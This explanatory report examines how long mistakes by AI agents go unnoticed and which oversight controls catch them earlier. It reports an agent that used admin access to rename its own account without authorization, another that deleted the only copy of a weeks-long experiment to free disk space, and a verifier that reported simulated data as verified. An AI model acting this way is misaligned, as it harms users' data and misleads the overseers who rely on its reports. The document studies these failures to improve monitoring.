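# Designing delegated AI work so that mistakes surface quickly

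## Delegated work and the time it takes to notice a mistake

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. It edits files, runs commands or sends messages, reads the results and chooses the next step. People give agents tasks that run for minutes or days, and they rarely watch every step. They notice some of the agent's mistakes immediately, while others stay hidden until something else depends on them. How long a mistake stays hidden depends partly on the mistake and partly on how people have arranged the work: what they can see, when the agent stops to ask, which checks run automatically, and which actions they can undo. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where version histories record when each line changed.

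### One misread rule

Suppose a gym asks an agent to write a function that calculates what each member owes. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent reads the existing code, writes the function, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. A *run* is everything from the instruction to that final message. The software around the agent keeps a *log* of its tool calls, while the agent writes the final message, its *self-report*. Before a risky step, such as installing a package, the software may show an *approval prompt*, where a person can allow or refuse that one action. The finished work goes to a colleague as a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the main code. The colleague reads it as a *diff*, which shows line by line what the change adds to and removes from each file.

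In this run the agent has treated refunds like cancellations, so a member who pays $60 and gets $60 back still has a total of $60. The tests pass because they contain no refund. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted this defect in one task of an experiment on people who supervise a coding agent, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. Rerunning the supplied example may not expose the defect, and a test with a cancelled charge does not. A test that pairs a charge with an equal refund exposes it, because the total should be zero.

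Suppose the agent introduces a mistake on a Monday by writing the wrong line. The mistake is visible in the diff, but only to a reader who thinks about refunds. The first obvious sign appears on Thursday, when a refund goes through but a total that should change does not. The member complains to the front desk the next Monday, and the front desk takes two days to pass the complaint to a programmer. This is an *escalation*, which means handing a warning or a decision to someone with the authority to act on it. The programmer notices the mistake on Wednesday and corrects it on Thursday.

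*Detection latency* is the time, or the number of steps, between an error's origin and the moment someone or something able to act on it notices it. Here it is nine days. For three of those days there was no outward sign of the error, and for the other six there was a sign, but it had not reached anyone who could use it. The repair took one more day. That ratio is plausible. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant agent system and judged that detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. The estimate covers only incidents in that one system that had a silent phase. Wu interprets latency as a measure of "observational distance", meaning that an error lasts longer the further it is from anything that observes it, and that the complexity of the code matters less.

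### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures when they discuss mistakes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *fault* is the cause of a deviation, an *error* is the deviating part of a system's state, which may lead to a failure, and a *failure* occurs when the delivered work or service is wrong. In the gym's billing system, the wrong line is the fault, and it lies dormant until a refund activates it. The $60 total in the database is the error. The failure occurs when a statement with that total goes out. If a later recalculation overwrites the total first, no failure occurs. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system.

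Which event counts as the fault, the error or the failure depends on the system under discussion. Within the agent's run, the misreading is the fault, the wrong line is the error, and the delivered pull request is the failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which the failure of one component acts as a fault in whatever receives its service. Delegated work involves many such handovers, so latency needs a fixed starting point. The useful one is the moment the deviation enters the agent's work, which here is when the agent wrote the line on Monday, not when it made the first wrong statement.

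In the same vocabulary, an error is latent until a message or signal indicates its presence, at which point it is detected. A *silent error* triggers no failed test, alarm or other outward sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI agents and gives one reason agents are prone to silent errors. Conventional integrity checks confirm that a stored item is intact, but an agent's notes can be intact and still false, because their correctness depends on what they mean and where they came from.

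*Error legibility* is how easily a reviewer can tell, from what they are shown, that something is wrong and where. The refund defect is hard to spot in a long diff but easy to spot in a single line that lists a charge of 60, a refund of 60 and a total of 60. Presentation also affects whether agents notice errors in the output of their own tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters all scored within a point of one another, although each calls for a different next step, so detection depended on whether the fault was explicit. The benchmark *RITE* (2026), which fed silent errors to agents in online-shopping workflows, found that they cut task success roughly in half and did more damage than matched explicit failures.

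### Why latency matters apart from the error rate

The average number of undetected errors in delegated work at any moment is the rate at which agents introduce errors multiplied by the average time each error goes unnoticed, so halving the error rate doesn't reduce that number if the time to notice doubles. If an agent introduces one error every ten days, the work contains 0.3 undetected errors on average when people notice each one after three days, and 2.5 when they take twenty-five.

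Each error also does more harm the longer it lasts, because later work builds on it. A second agent, asked for a revenue forecast, calls the billing function and uses its incorrect totals. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) quotes the software writer Steve McConnell's point that changing one sentence of a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

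A mistake can also have effects outside the system. Once the gym has charged a member's card, correcting the function does not return the money. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have erased its false belief that it had asked the right person, but would not have changed the account's name back.

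Delay also makes the cause harder to trace. On Monday the wrong total could have come from one new function, but nine days later it could have come from any change since. Direct evidence for this is limited. The closest comes from operating-system kernels, the core programs that manage a computer's memory and devices. In a use-after-free bug, a program keeps using memory it has already given back, and the crash may come much later and somewhere else. *SoK* (2026), a study of 6,946 fixed kernel bugs, places this type among those with the longest wait between crash and patch, and 40% of such bugs lacked a small C program that reproduces the crash. *SoK* cautions that its timestamps show where the delay occurs but don't identify a single cause.

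### The dispute over the cost of late fixes

Software engineering has long taught the stronger claim that a mistake costs much more to repair the later it is fixed. Barry Boehm reported the effect in 1976 and gave it its best-known form in his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm and Basili (2001) ranked it first in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than during requirements and design. They had added "often" to the earlier claim, noting that the ratio looked more like 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems and that good architecture lowered it even in large critical ones.

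Menzies and colleagues tested whether defects take longer to fix when they are found later, using 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged when each defect was introduced, when it was removed and how many minutes the removal took. A typical coding defect took 10 minutes to fix in code review and 13 in system testing. For requirements defects, the median rose from 13 minutes in the first review to 24 in system testing, and the 90th percentile rose from 42 to 126. The times varied so widely that almost none of the differences between phases were statistically significant, and the one exception was a threefold increase. Older literature had reported increases of 37 to 250 times, but Menzies and colleagues traced nearly all of its citations back to Boehm's 1981 book and related work.

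Their result has limits. Every project used the Team Software Process, a method with planned reviews at each stage, which may itself reduce the effort that late fixes take. The authors also used a strict test, counting the effect as present only if a late phase took more effort than all earlier phases together. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, while Boehm and Basili's hundredfold figure is about fixes made after it.

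*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 14,000 defects from open-source projects. In C and C++, defects that surfaced after release took more time and more complex changes to fix than those caught in testing. In Java, the effort was more uniform. The C and C++ result does not show that finding a bug later makes it harder to fix, because the bugs that escaped testing may have been harder to fix from the start.

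A hundredfold penalty is therefore a poor basis for planning agent work. A stronger reason to catch mistakes quickly is that damage accumulates until they are corrected, and repair time doesn't measure that damage. Correcting the gym's refund rule takes a few minutes whenever the mistake is found, but the longer it goes unnoticed, the more members receive wrong statements.

### How often people look, and how much they catch

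A simple model shows what determines latency. Let checks take place at a regular interval D, and let each check catch a given error with probability p, whatever the earlier checks did. The error enters at a random point between two checks, so the first check arrives after D/2 on average. It takes 1/p checks on average to catch the error, and every check after the first adds another D. The expected latency is

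D/2 + D(1/p − 1) = D(1/p − 1/2).

With daily checks that each have a 0.9 chance of catching a mistake (p = 0.9), the average delay before someone notices it is about 0.6 days. The delay rises to about 3.1 days with p = 0.28, the share of silent defects that participants resolved in the first round of the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Older research on automation describes two habits that lower p. *Automation complacency* is checking a system less when it usually works, and *automation bias* is following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

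The model's weak point is its assumption that every check has the same, independent chance of catching a mistake. If a test suite doesn't include a refund, rerunning it on unchanged code won't reveal a refund defect. Some defects are also harder to resolve than others. Nine of the twelve participants who faced the refund defect resolved it, compared with one of the twelve who faced a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back class bookings.

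Suppose half of all errors are fairly easy to see, with p = 0.5, and half are very hard, with p = 0.02. Daily checks find the easy ones after 1.5 days on average and the hard ones after 49.5, so the mean is 25.5 days. Putting the average catch rate of 0.26 into the formula gives only 3.3 days. The results differ because latency depends on 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, and catching easy errors quickly cannot offset that. After ten days, about 41% of all errors would remain, compared with 5% if every error had p = 0.26.

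| Catch rate per daily check | Mean latency in days |
|---|---|
| 0.9 for every error | 0.6 |
| 0.28 for every error | 3.1 |
| 0.5 for half the errors, 0.02 for the rest | 25.5 |
| 1.0 for half the errors, 0.02 for the rest | 25.0 |
| 0.5 for half the errors, 0.10 for the rest | 5.5 |

The last two rows matter for design. Catching every easy error cuts the average time to notice an error by half a day. Raising the catch rate for hard errors from one in fifty to one in ten cuts it by twenty days, while doubling the number of checks cuts it by just under thirteen. The hardest errors to see account for most of that average, and a team that measures its reviewers only by the overall share of errors they catch will not notice this.

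People who design delegated work can address this in several ways. They can have agents flag doubt, so that someone looks at a shaky step immediately instead of at the next scheduled check. This helps with the hard errors only if the agent has doubts about them, and an agent that has misread a rule may have none. Designers can also have agents leave changes in a form that people can review, which makes each check more likely to catch mistakes. Finally, they can have agents prefer reversible actions. These don't speed up discovery, but they make a late discovery less harmful if it comes within the *undo window*, the period during which someone can still reverse the effects.

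## Where an agent's run goes wrong and when it shows

Part of the delay in discovering a mistake builds up before the agent hands over any work. If an agent misreads a rule at step 5 of a 40-step run, it spends the remaining 35 steps building on the misreading, and a person who reads only the final message starts looking after the run ends. Researchers have measured this delay by searching the logs of failed runs for the step where the error entered, then counting the steps until something looked wrong.

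### Finding the step where the error entered

Much of this section draws on two public collections of runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass work to one another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer real-world questions. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Three experts marked the *decisive error* in each run, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

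*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 failure modes such as "step repetition" and "incorrect verification". Its dataset, MAST-Data, contains more than 1,600 annotated runs. A MAST label describes a symptom, which can have many causes. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, in which the original error was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread result in four and defective instructions in two.

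Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to their origin, using 88 runs from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. A language model, Claude, read each log in full and filled in a 38-field record, which included the origin (the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure), the symptom (the step at which the failing answer went out or the run ended) and anything in between that contradicted the error. In the Who&When runs, the median origin lay 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run's length. Most of the runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, but the longest was 126.

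Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the origins, and fabrications for another 26%. In one kind of fabrication, an agent passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which then reported success.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with seven models and three kinds of surrounding software. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, Claude drafted labels for the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and *lock-in*, the point after which the agent never got back on track. Two people checked and finalized each label. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

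In one of these runs, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output to mean it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

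In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, and two people independently marked the first mistake in each. In the failed runs they selected for a benchmark, the median first mistake came at about step 7 in computer-use runs with a median length of 24 steps, but at about step 14 of 23 in software engineering. The later figure may partly reflect their definition, which counts a mistake only when the agent commits to a decision that changes something, whereas Wang and colleagues count a false belief as soon as it enters the plan. In about 84% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so many failures never became visible during the run.

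### Eighty-one turns of waiting

The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows how an error can stay hidden while every step looks normal. Wang and colleagues use this run to illustrate their method, although it is not one of the 95. The agent was supposed to get an answer from Turner, then copy the code repository and start a server. It could have searched the directory for Turner, but it opened the user administration page. Wang and colleagues trace the error to the decision to rename the account, because nothing in the task authorized changes to user accounts.

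The agent addressed a message to Alex but sent it to the wrong colleague, and from then on it treated the question as asked. It kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and after 22 minutes the run ended with nothing copied and no server running.

Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside its own state. The waiting looked reasonable on any single turn, since people do wait after asking a colleague a question. Two of the results the agent received contained evidence of the mistake, but neither the agent nor any check flagged it. Comparing the message's recipient with the name in its greeting would have exposed the error before the waiting began. A rule that ends runs without progress would have cut the waiting short, but it would not have revealed what had gone wrong.

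### Evidence that agents do not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error was introduced. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but did nothing with it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

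*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, supports the same conclusion. It applied MAST labels to more than 1,600 failed runs, and the most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and verifying incorrectly.

Warnings did not help much either. Some agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). In another 14, an agent voiced doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

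That last result needs care because the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent noticed its error and fully corrected it. Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs, and 71% of those had recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but before lock-in, agents reacted to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. These are correlations, and the signals in hard tasks may be harder to interpret. Still, they suggest that agents often fail even when they have usable evidence of their errors.

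An agent may also notice a mistake and still be unable to repair it. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. In both software engineering and computer use, the recovery rates of agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points. Recovery depended much more on the kind of task. Software-engineering agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases yet solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages led them to a solution. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues describe these recovery figures as directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of their results.

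### Why a new plan can repeat the failure

An agent plans from its goal and its beliefs, so if it replans without correcting a false belief, the new plan depends on that belief too. Suppose someone had interrupted the waiting agent after ten turns and asked it to replan. With "Turner has received my question" still in its notes, it might have sent a reminder to the same person or decided to wait longer. Either plan would have failed for the same reason. To recover, the agent had to recheck where the message had gone and discard the false belief.

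In Magentic-One, one agent directs several others and keeps a record of progress that can flag loops. The agent often detected loops this way, but Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw them return in another form because the new plan changed the next action without correcting the belief that had caused the loop.

A run from Zhao and colleagues shows that an agent's final check can also rest on an earlier false belief. The agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use *sudo*, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It tried a second location, then settled on a third and set up the access rules there. Its final check confirmed that the rules were correct, even though the folder was in the wrong place.

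After lock-in, agents in 24% of the failed runs mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, and those runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. A repair that runs well past the usual length of a successful one is a reason to question the diagnosis.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

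For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues also recorded which controls could have observed the error and acted on the part of the system it affected. They could record several controls for the same run.

| Control | Share of runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| A task contract fixes the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 67% |
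| The agent re-checks its beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule ends runs that are making no progress | 40% |
| Every stored fact carries its source | 38% |
| A person reviews the work | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring also requires someone to know that there is an error and roughly where it began.

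These figures are best read as a list of candidate controls, because the same language model that annotated the logs judged which controls would have worked, and nobody re-ran the agents with the controls in place. Wang and colleagues have no figure for agreement with human annotators on their records. As a partial check, they compared their error origins with the decisive errors that people had marked in Who&When. The two matched in 40 of 88 runs, and the origin came earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin is compatible with the human label, because a wrong assumption was often in the plan for several steps before an agent acted on it. The tasks were also limited to benchmark questions and programming exercises in closed environments. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the sample contains almost no cases like the renamed account.

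The 74% for independent judges looks especially optimistic compared with the results of a test on partial logs. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the first part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. When the model raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs. It caught 28.8% when given the task's core requirements as well as its name. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Hindsight explains some of the difference, because an annotator with the whole log of a failed run knows that it contains an error.

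Even with the whole log, models struggle to identify where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, and the best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scout, a much smaller model they trained for this purpose, did better. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This selection improves results, but it happens after the runs have ended, so it doesn't catch errors any earlier within them.

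### How exact the location is

All of these studies depend on someone identifying one step as the point of failure, and people disagree about which. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose exactly the same point of failure in about 74% of cases. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels meant to mark the step where a run went wrong. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from different points along each run, and measured how often it succeeded. If a label is right, the chance of success should fall at that step. It did not fall at all for 66% of the labels from four judge models, or for five of the ten labels tested from a human annotator. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually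 over many steps, with no single step responsible for most of the loss.

Exact step numbers are therefore weak evidence. The finding that runs go wrong early is better supported, because it also appears when nobody has to judge the text of a log. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and at 27% for a second, weaker agent.

The logs can also mislead readers about who made the mistake. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the directing one for 21 of those failures.

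### Checking early and along the way

In 35 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while it was only reading. At that stage there is no diff to review and no new code to test, so a useful early check has to examine what the agent has concluded. Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors to information that the agent had, or could have checked, and misused. Unverified assumptions alone account for 31%. A natural time to check is after the agent has explored the problem and before it changes anything. The agent lists the assumptions behind its plan and tests the ones it can. In the website run, one command that prints the current folder would have exposed the error at step 3.

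Later checks have less time to catch an error than the gap between the error and its symptoms suggests. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues labeled, the median time between the decisive error and lock-in, the point after which the agent did not recover by itself, was one step, and 39% of the errors left no step in which to recover. A check every ten steps would usually come after lock-in, but it could still be worth having because a person or another program may be able to correct the error. It would also save work, since 82% of failed runs did not stop soon after lock-in.

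Uncaught errors lead to more errors. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The later a check comes, the more likely it is to find a consequence of the original error instead of the error itself.

Wang and colleagues give a simple model of how recovering from errors affects a long run. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a run that contains an error fails permanently with probability 0.05 or returns to a clean state with probability r. With r = 0, about 11% of runs have avoided permanent failure after 100 steps. That share rises to about 31% with r = 0.05 and about 64% with r = 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, but in the model a modest chance of catching and removing errors at each step can make a long run much more likely to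 avoid permanent failure.

A check at the end of a run can miss damage the agent did along the way. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The build succeeded, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

Frequent checks bring more false alarms, and how much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting runs where their measurements favored a fresh start over continuing raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, but finding that point took hundreds of trial continuations per run. They estimated that restarting wherever a judge model flagged a mistake lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the newest judges also flagged mistakes in eight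 of ten successful runs. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 0.07. An alarm from an unreliable judge is better used to make the agent re-check a specific assumption, which may take a single command and leaves a sound run intact.

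## How long mistakes last after the work is delivered

Mistakes in an agent's work can go unnoticed for days or weeks after delivery. Published figures come from three settings: a service that runs continuously, code merged into a project, and a company's investigation of its own agents. The figures are hard to compare because their start and end points differ. One measures the time until somebody notices an error, another the time until somebody repairs it, and a third the time until the faulty line of code disappears for any reason.

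### One assistant over eight weeks

Wu provides the most detailed record of a running service, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest, and sends Wu the results through messaging apps. The system has 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

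The 13-hour incident began when the agent finished a task and saved "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary filename, but the surrounding software reserved it. Whenever that file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a bare acknowledgment if it had nothing to report, and the software removed such acknowledgments before sending a message. As a result, every message the user sent that day got an empty reply, although each component was working as designed.

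In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system refused permission. Wu spent several weeks of that period testing and discarding six explanations, and elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation, so the figure includes time spent diagnosing the problem after it was noticed. The diagnosis took so long partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty output as normal.

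Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Tests caught almost none, partly because an error that a test catches never becomes a silent failure, so the 70% doesn't show that reading beats testing in general. Wu later set aside 30 minutes a week for reading the output, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did.

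Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the configuration checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the root cause lay in an aspect of the system nobody had thought to check. The checks Wu added afterward would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

All of this evidence comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the AI model that had helped build the system, and no outsider repeated the classification. An incident enters the record only after someone has noticed it and finished writing an analysis of it. Errors that no one had noticed by June 2 are therefore missing, and they may include some of the longest-lasting.

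### Errors that software swallows

In several of these incidents, one part of the system had detected the problem. Software *swallows* an error when one component detects it and another discards the report. Wu's daily audit swallowed errors from its own checks. A check could pass, fail or crash, but the function that wrote the summary counted only failures, so the audit ignored the checks that had crashed and reported that every rule held.

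Software can also report an error but lose the reason for it. The evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad response from another. Daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota, and the provider's reply included this explanation. The first component wrapped the reply in a generic error, the second never read the wrapped text, and the third kept only the code and its standard label. The user learned about the failure promptly but had no information to act on.

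In a third incident, a function searched for a configuration file in three places, all of them wrong. It then switched to a mode without filtering and logged the change, but nobody read the log entry for five days. The tests passed despite the mistake because the test files were where the function looked.

### How an error message became a news analysis

Four of the 22 incidents involved fabricated output, which Wu calls "fail-plausible". In one, a nightly job used a model to pick out notable points from about 290 notes, then used a model to combine them into themes. Some text collected from the web contained a malformed character. The software stopped halfway through writing a request, and the receiving service rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

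The failure was ordinary up to this point, but the job's logging function wrote its error messages to the same output channel as the notable points, so the next piece of code stored them as findings. The second model looked for a theme in them and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened. (Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did have a breach later, described below, but it was unrelated.) The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

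The most important repair was sending error messages to a separate channel, so that the model could no longer receive them as findings. Instructions not to invent facts were only a final safeguard.

Even a simple backup routine can fabricate output. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, the routine printed leftover section headings as if they were the review, and the status file recorded that the model had run. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. Readers can notice when a review is missing, but to detect a fabricated one, someone who knows what it should contain has to read it closely. That weakens the channel through which Wu's system caught most of its silent errors.

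### Warnings that stay in the code

Code offers much larger samples, because version histories record when each change was made. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) marked as coming from one of five AI coding assistants, across 6,299 public projects. They ran static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on each file before and after the commit. They counted a warning as an issue introduced by the assistant if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version.

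Most of the warnings behind that percentage concern things that don't make the program's results wrong, so it is not the share of AI errors that nobody has noticed. Among all the issues that Liu and colleagues identified, 89.3% were "code smells", such as an unused variable, which make code harder to maintain. Only 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. A maintainer may also see an unused variable and decide to leave it. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 warnings, about 14% did not point to a real issue.

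A warning can also disappear without anyone discovering a problem. If a developer deletes or rewrites a file for some other reason, every issue in it counts as resolved. And many errors never trigger a warning. The line in the gym's billing function that treats refunds like cancellations is valid code, so a study of this kind would probably never count it as either a surviving or a resolved issue.

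The survival rate is also a poor measure of how quickly developers remove issues. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for issues more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady pace, a far smaller share of the old ones should remain. Perhaps they remove most issues early and leave the rest, but the age groups also contain different projects and versions of the assistants, so the comparison can't show whether they do.

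A few individual cases in the study come closer to measuring latency:

| What the AI commit introduced | Time until a fix |
|---|---|
| Code that silently ignored every error when loading a file | Hours |
| An unused variable | One day |
| A named constant that the code never defined | More than three weeks |
| A variable that the code never defined | 42 days |
| A web request with no time limit | None so far, since December 2024 |

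Automatic tools seem to have exposed the first two mistakes. The title of one fixing commit mentions comments from an automated reviewer, and the title of the other mentions a warning from a code checker. The two undefined names crash the program only when someone runs that part of it. Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't represent a typical delay, and each interval ends when the mistake was fixed, not when it was discovered.

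*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that warnings and errors are different things. The study compared code whose comments credited an AI tool with similar human code from the same projects. The AI code triggered fewer warnings, 10.04 per thousand lines against 13.56, but was slightly more likely to need a later fix. Developers had changed the two kinds of code about equally often after seven days, but had changed the AI code more often after 30 and 90 days. The comparison is weakened because the human code came from before each project's first known use of AI, when working conditions may have been different. Much of the AI code also came from chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than agents.

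### Fixes, reverts and later bugs

A later fix is better evidence than a vanished warning that someone found an error. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked 4,505 merged pull requests from coding agents and found that 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a fix to one of the same files. When human annotators and a language model checked whether each fix corrected the earlier change, the share fell to 4.5%, so counting every such fix would have overstated the number of corrected pull requests about fivefold.

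The same study is one of the few that give dates for both the delivery of the work and the fix. Half of the pull requests that received a fix within 30 days received it in the first week, for agents and people alike. This figure excludes errors that surfaced after 30 days or that nobody has found, so it does not show that people discover half of all errors within a week.

Pull requests from agents had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix compared with human pull requests in the same projects (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Of the pull requests that fixed an agent's work, 69.6% came from the same agent. We can't tell from this who noticed the errors, since a person may have spotted them and told the agent to correct them.

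Other studies find no such disadvantage. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, matched by project and period. Agent pull requests were linked to later bugs about as often as human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers identified these links by searching for commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in their messages, then using a program to trace the repaired code back to the commits that had introduced it. In an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the commits this program flagged had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of the commits that had. If it makes such errors equally often for both groups, a real difference between them will look smaller than it is.

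Reverts, in which developers undo a whole change, are another possible measure. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a study by Kraishan in which no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than human code over 90 days, although developers reverted pull requests from one agent, Devin, more often. However, developers may revert code because their plans changed, not because it contained an error.

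*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked how long lines of code in 182 projects lasted before being changed, over about a year. Developers changed agent and human lines at similar overall rates, but made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to agent lines at a 46% higher rate. The burden of maintaining agent code was also about 6% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of work a project merged without review. This is a correlation, and projects that merge more work without review may differ in other ways.

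Comparisons of how long agent and human code lasts depend heavily on method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether each line or each pull request counts once. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most analyses. For Devin, when the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses that developers changed its code sooner than human code. That number fell to 3 when the researchers allowed for the fact that lines in one project often change together. When they compared code only within the same project, they detected no difference in any analysis.

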